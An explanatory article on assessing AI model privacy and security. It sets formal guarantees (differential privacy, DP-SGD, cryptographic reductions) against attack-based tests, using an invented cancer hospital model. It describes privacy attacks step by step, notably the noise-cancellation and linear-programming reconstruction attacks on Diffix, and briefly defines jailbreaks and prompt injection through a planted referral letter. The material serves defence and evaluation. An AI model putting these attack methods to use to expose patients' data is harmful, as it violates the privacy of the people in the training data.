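# Formal proofs and attack-based tests as ways to assess the privacy and security of AI models

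## Two ways to assess a model, and the attacker each assumes

Researchers use formal proofs and attack-based tests to assess whether an AI model gives away the data it learned from, and whether an outsider can make it misbehave by choosing what goes into it. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that no attacker of a stated kind can exceed a stated limit. An attack-based test is an experiment in which the tester plays the attacker and counts the attacks that succeed. Cryptographers are used to having proofs, but people who build AI models mostly work without them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) observes that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that developers adopt many protections because they seem to work, so a newly discovered attack may defeat them. The main exception in privacy is differential privacy, a property of a randomised training procedure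 under which adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output only by a limited amount.

The example from here on is an invented hospital that has trained a diagnostic model on the records of 20,000 patients from its cancer clinic. The model takes a scan and some blood values and returns the probability that a tumour has come back. The hospital wants to publish the model so that smaller clinics can use it. Its staff removed the names from the records first, but this gives patients little protection. In their survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) note that attackers can use other data to link anonymised records back to people, and that privacy measures without a formal guarantee have failed repeatedly.

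### The attacks at issue

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. A reconstruction attack recovers the contents of a record, and an extraction attack gets a generative model to output pieces of its training data. An evasion attack changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The hospital's model might then rate a scan with a tumour as clear. If the hospital also puts a chat assistant in front of the model, it faces two more attacks. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets round the restrictions on the assistant's output. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in text the assistant will process, such as a referral letter. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

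Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis when everyone in a model's training data has the same disease, though it may be the mildest of these attacks for a model of the general population. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a cancer. Its training data comes from cancer patients, so anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The invented hospital is in the same position. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they have already seen, and an attacker can collect the confidence value with a single query.

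### The attacker

How hard it is to attack a model depends on the attacker. A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access to the model, computing power and skill. Testers write down their assumptions about skill less often than the others.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), a classification of privacy attacks, distinguishes learning that someone is in the data from inferring one attribute of that person, singling a person out, and rebuilding records. It also distinguishes worst-case targets from randomly drawn ones. An insurer checking 5,000 applicants against the hospital's model and a journalist targeting one politician both want to learn whether someone is in the data, but an average success rate describes only the insurer's chances.

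Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge range from little more than the database's column headings to every record except one, and they also cover what the attacker knows about the model. Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, point out that the usual attacks rely on an unstated assumption that the attacker has a random sample from the same population and can train a model of the same design. A rival cancer clinic meets both conditions, but a curious employer may meet neither.

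An attacker with the least access can only type queries into a web page. One with more access has the finished model and all its weights, the numbers set by training, and one with still more can watch or alter each step of training. NIST uses "black box" for an attacker who can at most send queries, while Cummings and colleagues use it for one who has the final weights, so "query-only" and "full weights" are safer terms. The hospital decides this part of the threat model. Putting the model file online gives everyone the full weights, while keeping it on the hospital's own server limits outsiders to queries.

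Computing power used to be an obstacle to membership inference, because the attacker had to train more than a hundred reference models for comparison. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models with a newer method that uses one ready-made reference model and requires no training, so it can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The attacks scored 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. The members and non-members came from different datasets, so some of that score may reflect differences between the datasets rather than memorised patients, although a real attacker could exploit those differences just as well.

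Skill is the hardest part of an attacker to specify. Two testers with the same access and computers can get different results because one studies the defence and designs an attack around it (an adaptive attack) while the other runs a script from a library. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that empirical checks of privacy guarantees often use weak attacks with a single signal, such as the model's error on a record, and so risk underestimating the worst case. NIST describes the same problem in evasion research, where published defences had held against weak attackers but stronger attackers then broke them. It also warns that tests of chat models may miss what people with more time, resources or luck would find.

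A proof of differential privacy holds however skilled the attacker is, even if they have all the records but one, any outside knowledge and unlimited computing power. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy, clips each example's influence and adds random noise at every step. Its usual analysis assumes the attacker also sees every intermediate model. Cummings and colleagues think this attacker is, in many settings, far too strong to help anyone choose a privacy level. They studied the birth dataset that Israel's Ministry of Health published with differential privacy in February 2024, and concluded that the field also needs guarantees against attackers who know less.

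### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the hospital trains its model with differential privacy at ε = 1. The number ε (epsilon) is the main part of the privacy budget, and a smaller value means a stronger guarantee. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) state in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that an attacker who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of guessing whether a record was in the training data can be right at most 73 percent of the time. This upper bound on leakage holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, because anything an attacker does with the published model is a computation on the output of training, and no such computation can weaken the guarantee.

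Suppose a tester attacks the same model and is right 60 percent of the time, over enough trials to rule out luck. This gives a lower bound on ε of about 0.4, so the true ε of the training procedure lies between about 0.4 and 1. As Hafner and Sun stress, the lower bound depends on the attack used. A better attack may raise it, but would not change the upper bound of 1 set by the proof.

The same two statements apply to manipulated scans, where they concern the size of the change. A robustness certificate proves that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer for a given input. If a tester finds a harmful change of some larger size, no valid certificate for that scan can cover changes that large.

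The gap between the two bounds could exist because the proof overstates the possible leakage, or because the tester had fewer powers than the attacker in the proof. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by attacking models trained on images of handwritten digits at ε = 2. They started with an attacker who sees only predictions and added powers step by step, up to one who tampers with the training updates and watches the intermediate models. With all the powers, the measured leakage reached the proven limit, so the limit cannot be lowered under those assumptions. With realistic powers, the leakage stayed far below that limit.

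It is hard for the hospital to know whether it can safely assume a weaker attacker. Every proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. As Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, a successful attack will eventually expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation will ever correct a wrong assumption that they can. In that case, the hospital keeps adding noise it doesn't need, which makes its model less accurate. Experiments like those of Nasr and colleagues help somewhat, since they measure how much each of the attacker's powers improves an attack, but only for the attacks that the experimenters thought of.

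### Reading a proof and an attack together

The hospital will often have both a proof and attack-based test results for one model. Proofs vary in strength. At ε = 1, an attacker guessing whether a record was in the training data can be right at most 73 percent of the time. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97 percent, which is hardly a limit, and a model with no proof has no guaranteed limit.

If the proof is strong and the attack fails, the hospital may rely on the proven limit for the harms and attackers that the proof covers, just as it could have before the attack. The failed attack adds modest evidence that the software has no gross error, and how much it adds depends on how good the attack was. *DIME* (2026), a paper on membership attacks against image-generating diffusion models, takes this view of earlier results in which existing attacks failed against differentially private training. It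 tests the defence again with its own attack, on the grounds that defeating only weaker attacks is a much less interesting result. A membership attack, whether it succeeds or fails, gives no evidence about manipulated scans or jailbreaks.

A successful attack is often consistent with a strong proof. The attacker may have stayed within the proven limit: a score of 60 percent counts as a success, but a bound of 73 percent permits it. Or the attacker may have targeted something the proof never covered. Differential privacy protects individual training records. NIST notes that it gives no guarantee against someone who copies the model itself, and that several teams tried it without success against attacks that infer properties of whole groups in the data. The proof may also cover a smaller unit than the attack measures. When Knolle and colleagues trained medical models at ε = 1, the attack scored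 above the limit implied by the proof for some patients. The proof was sound, but it applied to individual records, and many patients had contributed several. If the invented hospital holds five scans of the same woman, a guarantee for one scan gives her weaker protection as a patient. The researchers expected this, and their remedy is to do the privacy accounting per patient.

If the attack stayed within every assumption and still beat the limit, the claim is false. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes how auditors use this to test a claimed ε, which caps the share of real members that an attack can flag for any given share of false alarms. If an attack beats that cap, the hospital should look for a bug in its training code or an error in the proof before it publishes anything.

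If a model has only a weak proof and an attack on it succeeds, it leaks at least as much as the attack showed to anyone with at least that attacker's means. How much more it leaks is unknown. The measured size of a leak also depends on whether the tester looks at averages or at individuals. Knolle and colleagues found that average attack success on medical models was close to guessing, while a small group of patients was almost completely exposed. A hospital that reported only the average would have called such a model safe. On a set of dermatology images, the share of patients with a score of 0.95 or more rose from none with a small network to one in ten with a much larger one.

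The hardest combination to interpret is a weak proof with a failed attack, which is common because developers like the accuracy that a large ε allows. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports four membership attacks on models with ε between 0.1 and 8. All four did about as well as guessing, even at 8, and the researchers suggest that loose guarantees may offer meaningful protection. They may well be right, but the scores are aggregates from four particular attacks, and Knolle and colleagues saw aggregate scores near guessing in models that exposed some patients.

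The pattern is more extreme for reconstruction. Swanberg and colleagues cite experiments in which the best available reconstruction attacks failed against DP-SGD with ε anywhere from a hundred to a billion, values at which the membership guarantee is meaningless. A reasonable explanation is that reproducing a whole record is far harder than answering yes or no about membership. A weak proof therefore leaves open whether the hospital's model leaks, and so does a failed attack. Herley mentions that he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which could be because nobody could have guessed it or because nobody tried.

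## What cryptography proves and what it leaves to testing

The one-time pad is the simplest cipher with a complete proof of security, and no amount of computing time helps an attacker break it. Suppose a hospital wants to send a clinic a single bit, which is 1 if a tumour has come back and 0 if it has not. They have already chosen a secret key bit by tossing a coin. If the key is 0, the hospital sends the message unchanged, and if the key is 1, it flips the message. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 knows that either the message was 1 and the key 0, or the message was 0 and the key 1. Because the coin was fair, seeing the 1 does not change the eavesdropper's estimate of how likely a relapse is. Longer messages need a fresh key bit for every message bit.

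Cryptographers call this unconditional security because it holds no matter how much computing power the attacker has. It requires a secret key as long as everything the hospital will ever send, with no part used twice. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the cryptographer Schneier (2026) considers one-time pads unusable outside niche applications, because designing a good cipher is easy compared with delivering and guarding such long keys.

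### Reductions and hardness assumptions

Practical ciphers use short keys, so an attacker with unlimited time could try them all. Cryptographers therefore aim to prove only that no attacker with limited computing power does noticeably better than guessing. One standard definition uses a game in which the attacker submits two messages, the defender encrypts one chosen by coin toss, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length n wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n^c for every constant c. The definition covers every attack within the time limit, including those nobody has thought of, so no number of failed attacks can prove that a scheme meets it.

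The attacker in this game also knows how the cipher works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Differential privacy follows the same rule. The attacker may know the training algorithm, ε and how much noise the hospital adds, and only the random draws stay secret.

Most proofs of this kind are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. In Rabin encryption, for example, the public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message x, the sender squares it and transmits the remainder after division by N, so reading messages means finding square roots of remainders.

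Suppose someone wants to factor 77 using a program that does this. They pick 10, whose square leaves remainder 23, and give the program only the 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares with that remainder (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the program cannot tell which one they picked, so on average it returns 32 or 45 half the time. 32 differs from 10 by 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and 45 differs from 10 by 35, which shares the factor 7. If the program returns 10 or 67, they try again with another starting number. The same steps work for an N of any size, so a program that reads Rabin messages can also factor N. If factoring a large N is infeasible, no such program exists.

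Nobody has proved that factoring is infeasible. The belief that it is infeasible is a hardness assumption, an unproven claim that a problem cannot be solved in practical time. Schneier calls proving such claims one of the great open problems of computer science.

A reduction's guarantee applies only to the attackers in its threat model, who in this case can only intercept messages. If the hospital's server decrypts whatever strangers send it and returns the result, a stranger can use the server as the square-root program and factor N, even though the theorem is still true.

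### The case for unproven methods

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is one of the world's most widely used ciphers, but its security has no reduction to a hard problem. It encrypts the bulk of a message once the two sides have agreed on a key. Francis (2019), in *Formal versus Empirical Approaches to Data Anonymity*, contrasts it with elliptic curve cryptography, a public-key method for agreeing on that key, which he says does have such a reduction. Users accept the uncertainty of AES because elliptic curves are far too slow for bulk data. When NIST asked for candidates in 1997, its eight pages of requirements called for speed and resistance to all known attacks, but not for a formal guarantee. Researchers have attacked AES ever since, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

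Schneier expects public-key methods to be easier targets than AES for AI systems that are good at mathematics. The algebraic structure that makes a reduction possible can also help a mathematician attack these methods, whereas AES consists mostly of deliberate scrambling.

Francis wants the same tolerance for data anonymity. He compares Diffix, an anonymisation system without a proof, to AES, and differential privacy to elliptic curves. He discloses that he is the main inventor of Diffix and a co-founder of Aircloak, the company that sells it. He argues that cryptographers accept an unproven cipher where proven ones are too slow, so privacy researchers should accept unproven anonymisation where the proven kind destroys too much of the data's value. As evidence, he describes trying two tools. A Harvard tool with ε set to 0.5 gave useful answers to five questions about a California dataset,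 but those questions used up the whole privacy budget. Another tool, with ε set to 2, replaced every value in a table of 5,369 rows with an asterisk. Two trials by a competitor are weak evidence, though the complaint about usefulness is common.

Francis concedes that the analogy between AES and Diffix is loose. AES is much simpler, and hundreds of researchers had studied it for decades, while Diffix was less than three years old and only a handful of people had studied it. A reviewer had told him that unproven methods reopen an arms race that differential privacy had ended. Francis thinks the race never stopped, because hardly anyone uses differential privacy. He thinks defenders can manage it by publishing their designs and paying people to attack them.

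### What happened to Diffix

Diffix sits between an analyst and a database and answers questions such as how many male patients aged 37 live in a certain postcode. It suppresses very small counts and adds noise to the rest. Each condition in the question contributes two noise terms, one that depends only on the condition's wording and one that also depends on which people match. The noise is "sticky", meaning the same question always gets the same noise, so an analyst cannot average it away by repeating the question. Aircloak therefore set no limit on the number of questions.

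*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack in which the noise itself reveals private information. In the hospital's case, the attacker would know enough facts about Bob to single him out and want to learn whether he has relapsed. They first request the number of patients without a relapse who share most of those facts, then repeat the request but exclude anyone who shares one further fact with Bob. Only Bob can be in the first group and not the second. If he has relapsed, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical and the noise tied to their members cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If he has not, the groups differ by one person and that noise does not cancel.

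The attacker then repeats the pair of questions with redundant conditions, such as "older than 15" for patients aged 23. These conditions leave the groups unchanged but introduce new noise. If the difference between the two answers stays steady, Bob has relapsed, and if it varies, he has not.

The researchers ran the attack on their own reimplementation of Diffix with four datasets. It correctly inferred the secret attribute for 87 to 97 percent of all records, with a median of 304 queries per person. A version that needed at most 32 queries targeted 55.4 percent of people and inferred the attribute correctly for 91.7 percent of them. The attack worked just as well when the researchers replaced one dataset's secret attribute with random values, so it was not simply guessing from correlations. However, the attacker had to know between six and forty of the victim's attributes, depending on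 the dataset. Aircloak had dismissed an earlier attack by the same team as impractical because its assumptions rarely held in real data. The newer attack queries the system to check whether its assumptions hold.

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Aircloak's real product during the company's bounty programme, which ran from December 2017 to May 2018. They relied on a 2003 theorem, which says that if a system answers enough counting questions about random subsets of n people, with noise much smaller than √n, an attacker can rebuild nearly the whole column of secret values. Each noisy answer is an approximate equation, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the values that best fit all the equations.

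Asking about random subsets was difficult because naming people one by one takes many conditions, and Diffix adds noise for each. Cohen and Nissim found a single condition that selected about half the clients more or less at random. It raised each client's ID number to a fractional power and checked one digit of the result. They used 3,500 queries for each of four groups of bank clients and recovered the status of every loan. The four groups held 455 records (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020, *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*).

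Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In a second bounty programme in 2020, another team used the latitude of taxi pick-ups, which Diffix did not class as identifying, and recovered how passengers had paid with over 95 percent accuracy. Aircloak tightened the rules again. In 2022, the automated search in *QuerySnout* found attacks on Diffix and two other systems that matched or beat the ones experts had designed by hand. An attack in the same paper on a simple differentially private system came close to the best accuracy possible at ε = 5 and 10, which are loose privacy settings.

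One working attack is enough to expose the data, though Francis counts the first bounty programme as a success because only two of about thirty participants broke the system and the fixes were not onerous. The comparison with AES also fails because each patch made Diffix a somewhat different system with a shorter record. AES has kept the same design for over two decades, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. The 2003 theorem, which has no counterpart for AES, had also already shown that no system can safely give accurate answers to unlimited questions of the right kind, so Aircloak could only try to stop people asking them.

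Empirical research on anonymity may still be worthwhile. Gadotti and colleagues think that systems without formal proofs could be adequate in many settings if the operator also requires users to log in, charges for each query and watches for suspicious ones. *QueryCheetah* (2024) says that researchers have studied attacks on Diffix more than on any other real-world system of its type, so rivals with fewer known vulnerabilities may have had less scrutiny.

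### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

New discoveries can also affect the security of cryptography with a mathematical foundation. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of such discoveries about some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms or say whether it involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

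On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They do not name any algorithm or say how much weaker it is than people thought, and they are withholding their methods.

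Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. None of the official statements confirms this. If Valsorda is right, the weakness is in Francis's example of a method with a mathematical foundation, not in AES, which is Francis's example of a method without one.

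Weakening an assumption behind a cipher does not always break the cipher. On 30 November, Anthropic published an unrelated result, a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that outside cryptographers found the attack would take more computation than attacks already known.

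If a hardness assumption fails, the reduction is still a correct theorem. Breaking the scheme is still as hard as solving the problem, but the problem is easier than people thought, so the scheme was always weaker than it seemed. The hospital can switch to another cipher, but this will not protect encrypted records that someone has already copied.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in cryptography must come from systems withstanding rigorous scrutiny and changing in response to discoveries, rather than from an absence of attacks. She won the Turing Award for helping to found the theory behind these proofs, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In her view, schemes with security proofs still need people trying to break them. A reduction lets researchers concentrate on one short problem instead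 of every scheme that depends on it, but if that problem turns out to be easy, all those schemes lose the support of their proofs at once.

### Differential privacy and its random numbers

The proof of differential privacy uses no hardness assumption. The 73 percent limit at ε = 1 follows from the probabilities with which the training procedure draws its noise, so no discovery about factoring or elliptic curves can raise it. Francis doubts that the method is useful but agrees that the uncertainty comes from randomness and that nobody can "solve" a coin toss. Differential privacy resembles the one-time pad in this respect, except that it allows a limited leak.

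Training a model with a million weights for a thousand steps takes a billion noise values, which programs produce with a pseudorandom generator that stretches a short random seed, of perhaps 256 bits, into a long stream of numbers. An attacker with unlimited computing power who saw every intermediate model could try all the seeds, find the one that fits and subtract the noise. The guarantee for the running program therefore holds only against attackers with limited computing power, and it relies on the hardness assumption that they cannot tell the generator's output from true randomness.

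Engineers often build cryptographic generators from AES or similar components, so the hospital's privacy proof may depend in practice on a cipher that people trust because attacks on it have failed. Relying on such a cipher is probably safe, given Schneier's view that these ciphers are harder to attack than public-key methods, and much safer than relying on the ordinary statistical generators that some software uses by mistake. If someone did find a weakness in the generator, the hospital could retrain with a different one, but this would not protect patients whose records were used to train a model it had already published.

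## What differential privacy proves about a trained model

If the hospital's random numbers are good, everything that differential privacy guarantees follows from one inequality. Write M for the training procedure, and D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ by one record. An event E is any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and for all events E,

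Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Differential privacy applies to any two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. For any property the trained model might have, the probability that it has that property after training on one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability after training on the other, plus δ.

Suppose that without the record of one patient, Anna, the hospital has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that rates a certain scan above 0.9. At ε = 1, with negligible δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent. It can't lower the chance below 0.37 percent, because the inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped.

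These probabilities come only from the random choices made during training. The definition assumes nothing about the patients, so "for all neighbouring datasets" includes datasets with very unusual patients and absurd datasets that nobody would collect. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal stress that the guarantee belongs to the training procedure. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting the model file, because a procedure without the guarantee could produce the same weights.

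The δ term allows for rare failures. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends setting δ below one divided by the number of records. To see why, suppose a procedure publishes each patient's full record with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet with 20,000 patients and δ = 1/20,000 it exposes one patient on average. The definition allows this kind of failure, but the training method described below does not fail this way, because its protection weakens gradually in unlucky runs.

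### Why it covers attacks nobody has invented

Any membership attack takes the published model and answers whether Anna was in the data. The models for which it answers yes form an event E. The inequality holds for all events, including E, so the probability that the attack answers yes when Anna is in the data is at most e^ε times the probability that it answers yes when she is not, plus δ. This limit applies even to attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the attack makes random choices, the limit holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and so for the average over them.

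The same argument shows that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the patient records again. This property is known as post-processing. The hospital can therefore compress the model, merge it with another or connect it to a chat assistant. But if the hospital trains ten versions and publishes the one that scores best on its patients, the proof has to cover all ten training runs and the scoring.

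The attacker's knowledge doesn't matter either, because the inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual proof as a game in which a challenger trains on one of two neighbouring datasets, and an attacker who has both datasets and all the training settings must work out which one it was. Abadi and colleagues also allow the attacker to control the other records, which could happen if a developer collects data from the public. The attacker's computing power is irrelevant because the inequality compares probabilities and sets no limit on how long an attack takes.

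The attacker may also have outside information. Netflix published anonymised viewing histories, and researchers identified subscribers by matching the histories with the Internet Movie Database (Dwork and Roth, 2014, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*). Under differential privacy, the film database would be essentially no more useful against a subscriber whose records were included than against one whose records were not.

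### How DP-SGD trains a model

Abadi and colleagues published DP-SGD in its current form in 2016. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that no other algorithm offers a better trade-off between proven privacy and accuracy.

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of records and computes how a small change in each weight would change the model's error on them. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight, and the program moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each patient affects the finished model through many such steps, and in general nobody can say usefully how strong the total effect is. Noise added only at the end would have to cover the worst conceivable case, which, as Abadi and colleagues explain, would destroy the model's usefulness. DP-SGD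 instead limits each record's influence within every step:

1. Draw a random batch. Each record enters independently with probability q, so the size of the batch varies.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient g by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length (its norm) and C is a chosen threshold. Gradients longer than C shrink to length C and keep their direction, and shorter ones stay as they are.
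4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add noise to every number in the sum. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights with the result.

Suppose a batch contains three patients whose gradients have norms 0.5, 2 and 10, and the clipping threshold C is 1. Clipping divides the gradients by 1, 2 and 10, so their new norms are 0.5, 1 and 1. If all three gradients point the same way, clipping reduces the length of their sum from 12.5 to 2.5 and the third patient's contribution from 10 to 1. Removing any one patient now changes the sum by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a change of that size.

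Differential privacy works better on large datasets because the sum of the gradients can grow with the number of records while the noise stays the same size. With a noise multiplier of 10, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 10, so a model trained on three patients would learn almost nothing. With 20,000 patients, partly aligned gradients can add up to thousands.

The order of clipping and averaging matters for privacy. Many developers clip gradients for other reasons, and they can do it after averaging. Suppose the first two patients' gradients point left, and the third patient's points right and is long enough to make the average point right. If the third patient leaves, the average points left. Clipping the average to length 1 would limit its length but still let one patient reverse its direction.

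Clipping also has a drawback. A large gradient usually means the model is badly wrong about a patient, perhaps because her tumour is rare, so clipping removes the most information from the patients who differ most from the others.

Wang and colleagues argue that software can leak more than the usual proof allows if its last step divides by the actual size of the dataset or batch. Dividing by a fixed public number adds no privacy loss, because it is post-processing.

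### Adding up the steps

A single step reveals little about Anna, but an attacker who sees the results of many steps gets many hints about her. Composition theorems bound the total leakage, even though each step starts from the model that the earlier steps produced. The simplest theorem adds up the values of ε and δ, so a hundred steps with ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10.

This total is a valid upper bound, but it is usually much too high. Because of the noise, some steps provide evidence that Anna is in the data and others that she isn't, and this evidence partly cancels out. Theorems that account for this give an ε for DP-SGD that, with suitable settings, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

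Random batches also improve privacy. If q is 0.01, Anna's record is used in about one step in a hundred, and the attacker does not know which ones. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives the intuition that a procedure that first discards each record with probability one half should be about twice as private, since everyone it discards has perfect privacy. The improvement depends on the software actually drawing its batches at random.

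Developers use a program called a privacy accountant to track the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues invented a better one and applied it to a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem of the time gave 9.34. Both values describe the same training run, with the same noise and the same true leakage, so the lower ε came only from a better proof.

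The hospital should not expect another improvement of that size. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reports that current privacy accountants give bounds very close to the leakage that auditors have measured when they could choose the whole training dataset.

### A worked case

The arithmetic is easiest with full-batch training, where every step uses every patient's data. Suppose the hospital trains this way for 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 10.

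Dong and colleagues measure privacy by comparison with a guessing game. An attacker sees one number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on either 0 or μ, and has to say which curve it came from. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, working out from the output which one was used is at least as hard as this game. When μ is small, the two curves overlap almost completely, so the attacker can do little better than chance.

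In one step of the hospital's training, Anna's record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10C. Her effect is therefore at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so μ = 0.1 for that step. Lowering the clipping threshold C does not improve the guarantee, because the noise shrinks by the same factor.

Now suppose the attacker adds up the results of all 100 steps. Anna's contributions come to at most 100C. The noise values are independent and partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total is only √100 × 10C, which is also 100C. Her effect is now at most one standard deviation. The composition theorem of Dong and colleagues gives the same answer and shows that no cleverer use of the 100 results can beat it:

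μ = √(0.1² + 0.1² + … + 0.1²) = √100/10 = 1

To halve μ, the hospital would have to double the noise or train for a quarter as many steps.

An exact formula converts μ into pairs of ε and δ. If Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, then

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For μ = 1 it gives these pairs, all of which are true of the same training run:

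| ε | δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0015 |
| 4.4 | 0.00001 |
| 6.2 | 0.000000001 |

The hospital has 20,000 patients, so it needs δ below 0.00005 and would probably report ε = 4.4 with δ = 10⁻⁵. A more cautious hospital could choose a smaller δ, report ε = 6.2 for the same model, and appear to offer less privacy. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than doing so with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, despite the larger ε. They want developers to report μ instead, and show that it describes DP-SGD almost perfectly under common settings. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) observe in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that final guarantees are still almost always reported as ε and δ.

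The result μ = 1 also assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record. Some researchers, including Dong and colleagues, instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by replacing one record with another. A replacement removes one gradient and adds another, and both changes can shift the sum by C in the same direction, so the maximum change doubles. The same run then has μ = 2, or ε of about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Anyone comparing two models by their ε has to check the definition of neighbours as well as δ.

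### Patients with several records

The definition of neighbours also determines who or what the guarantee protects. In the experiments of Abadi and colleagues, neighbouring datasets differ by one image and its label. This guarantee is weaker for a patient with several scans. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ for one record becomes kμ for a group of k records. If Anna has five scans in the data, the hospital's μ of 1 per scan is a μ of 5 for her. Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 1 as borderline and a μ of 3 as basically no privacy.

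The hospital can fix this by treating the patient as the unit, as Knolle and colleagues recommend. Neighbouring datasets then differ by all of one patient's records, and the program adds up each patient's gradients before clipping the total. Anna's five scans together can now change the overall sum by at most C, so μ = 1 applies to her as a person, but the model learns less from her additional scans.

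Protecting each patient does not fully protect information that appears in other people's records. If Anna carries a hereditary mutation, her sister's file may mention it. The problem is worse for text. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, a critique of current practice in private learning, point out that some developers protect individual sentences when they train language models, which they consider insufficient unless someone first removes all repeated references to a sensitive fact. If 40 sentences in a collection of emails mention Anna's diagnosis, a μ of 0.1 per sentence becomes a μ of 4 for the diagnosis. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of mentions, but the hospital would have to know that number for each fact, and for a large collection of text it usually won't.

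### Facts about the population

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning things about Anna that they could have learned without her record. In the standard example, which Dwork and Roth use, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premium. The study would have affected him whether or not he took part, so Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak.

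The 2020 US census led to a public dispute over this distinction. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 data, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) replied that the predictions depend on a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so a person's prediction may change if they move across the country. It argued that if such inferences counted as privacy violations, science would count as a privacy attack.

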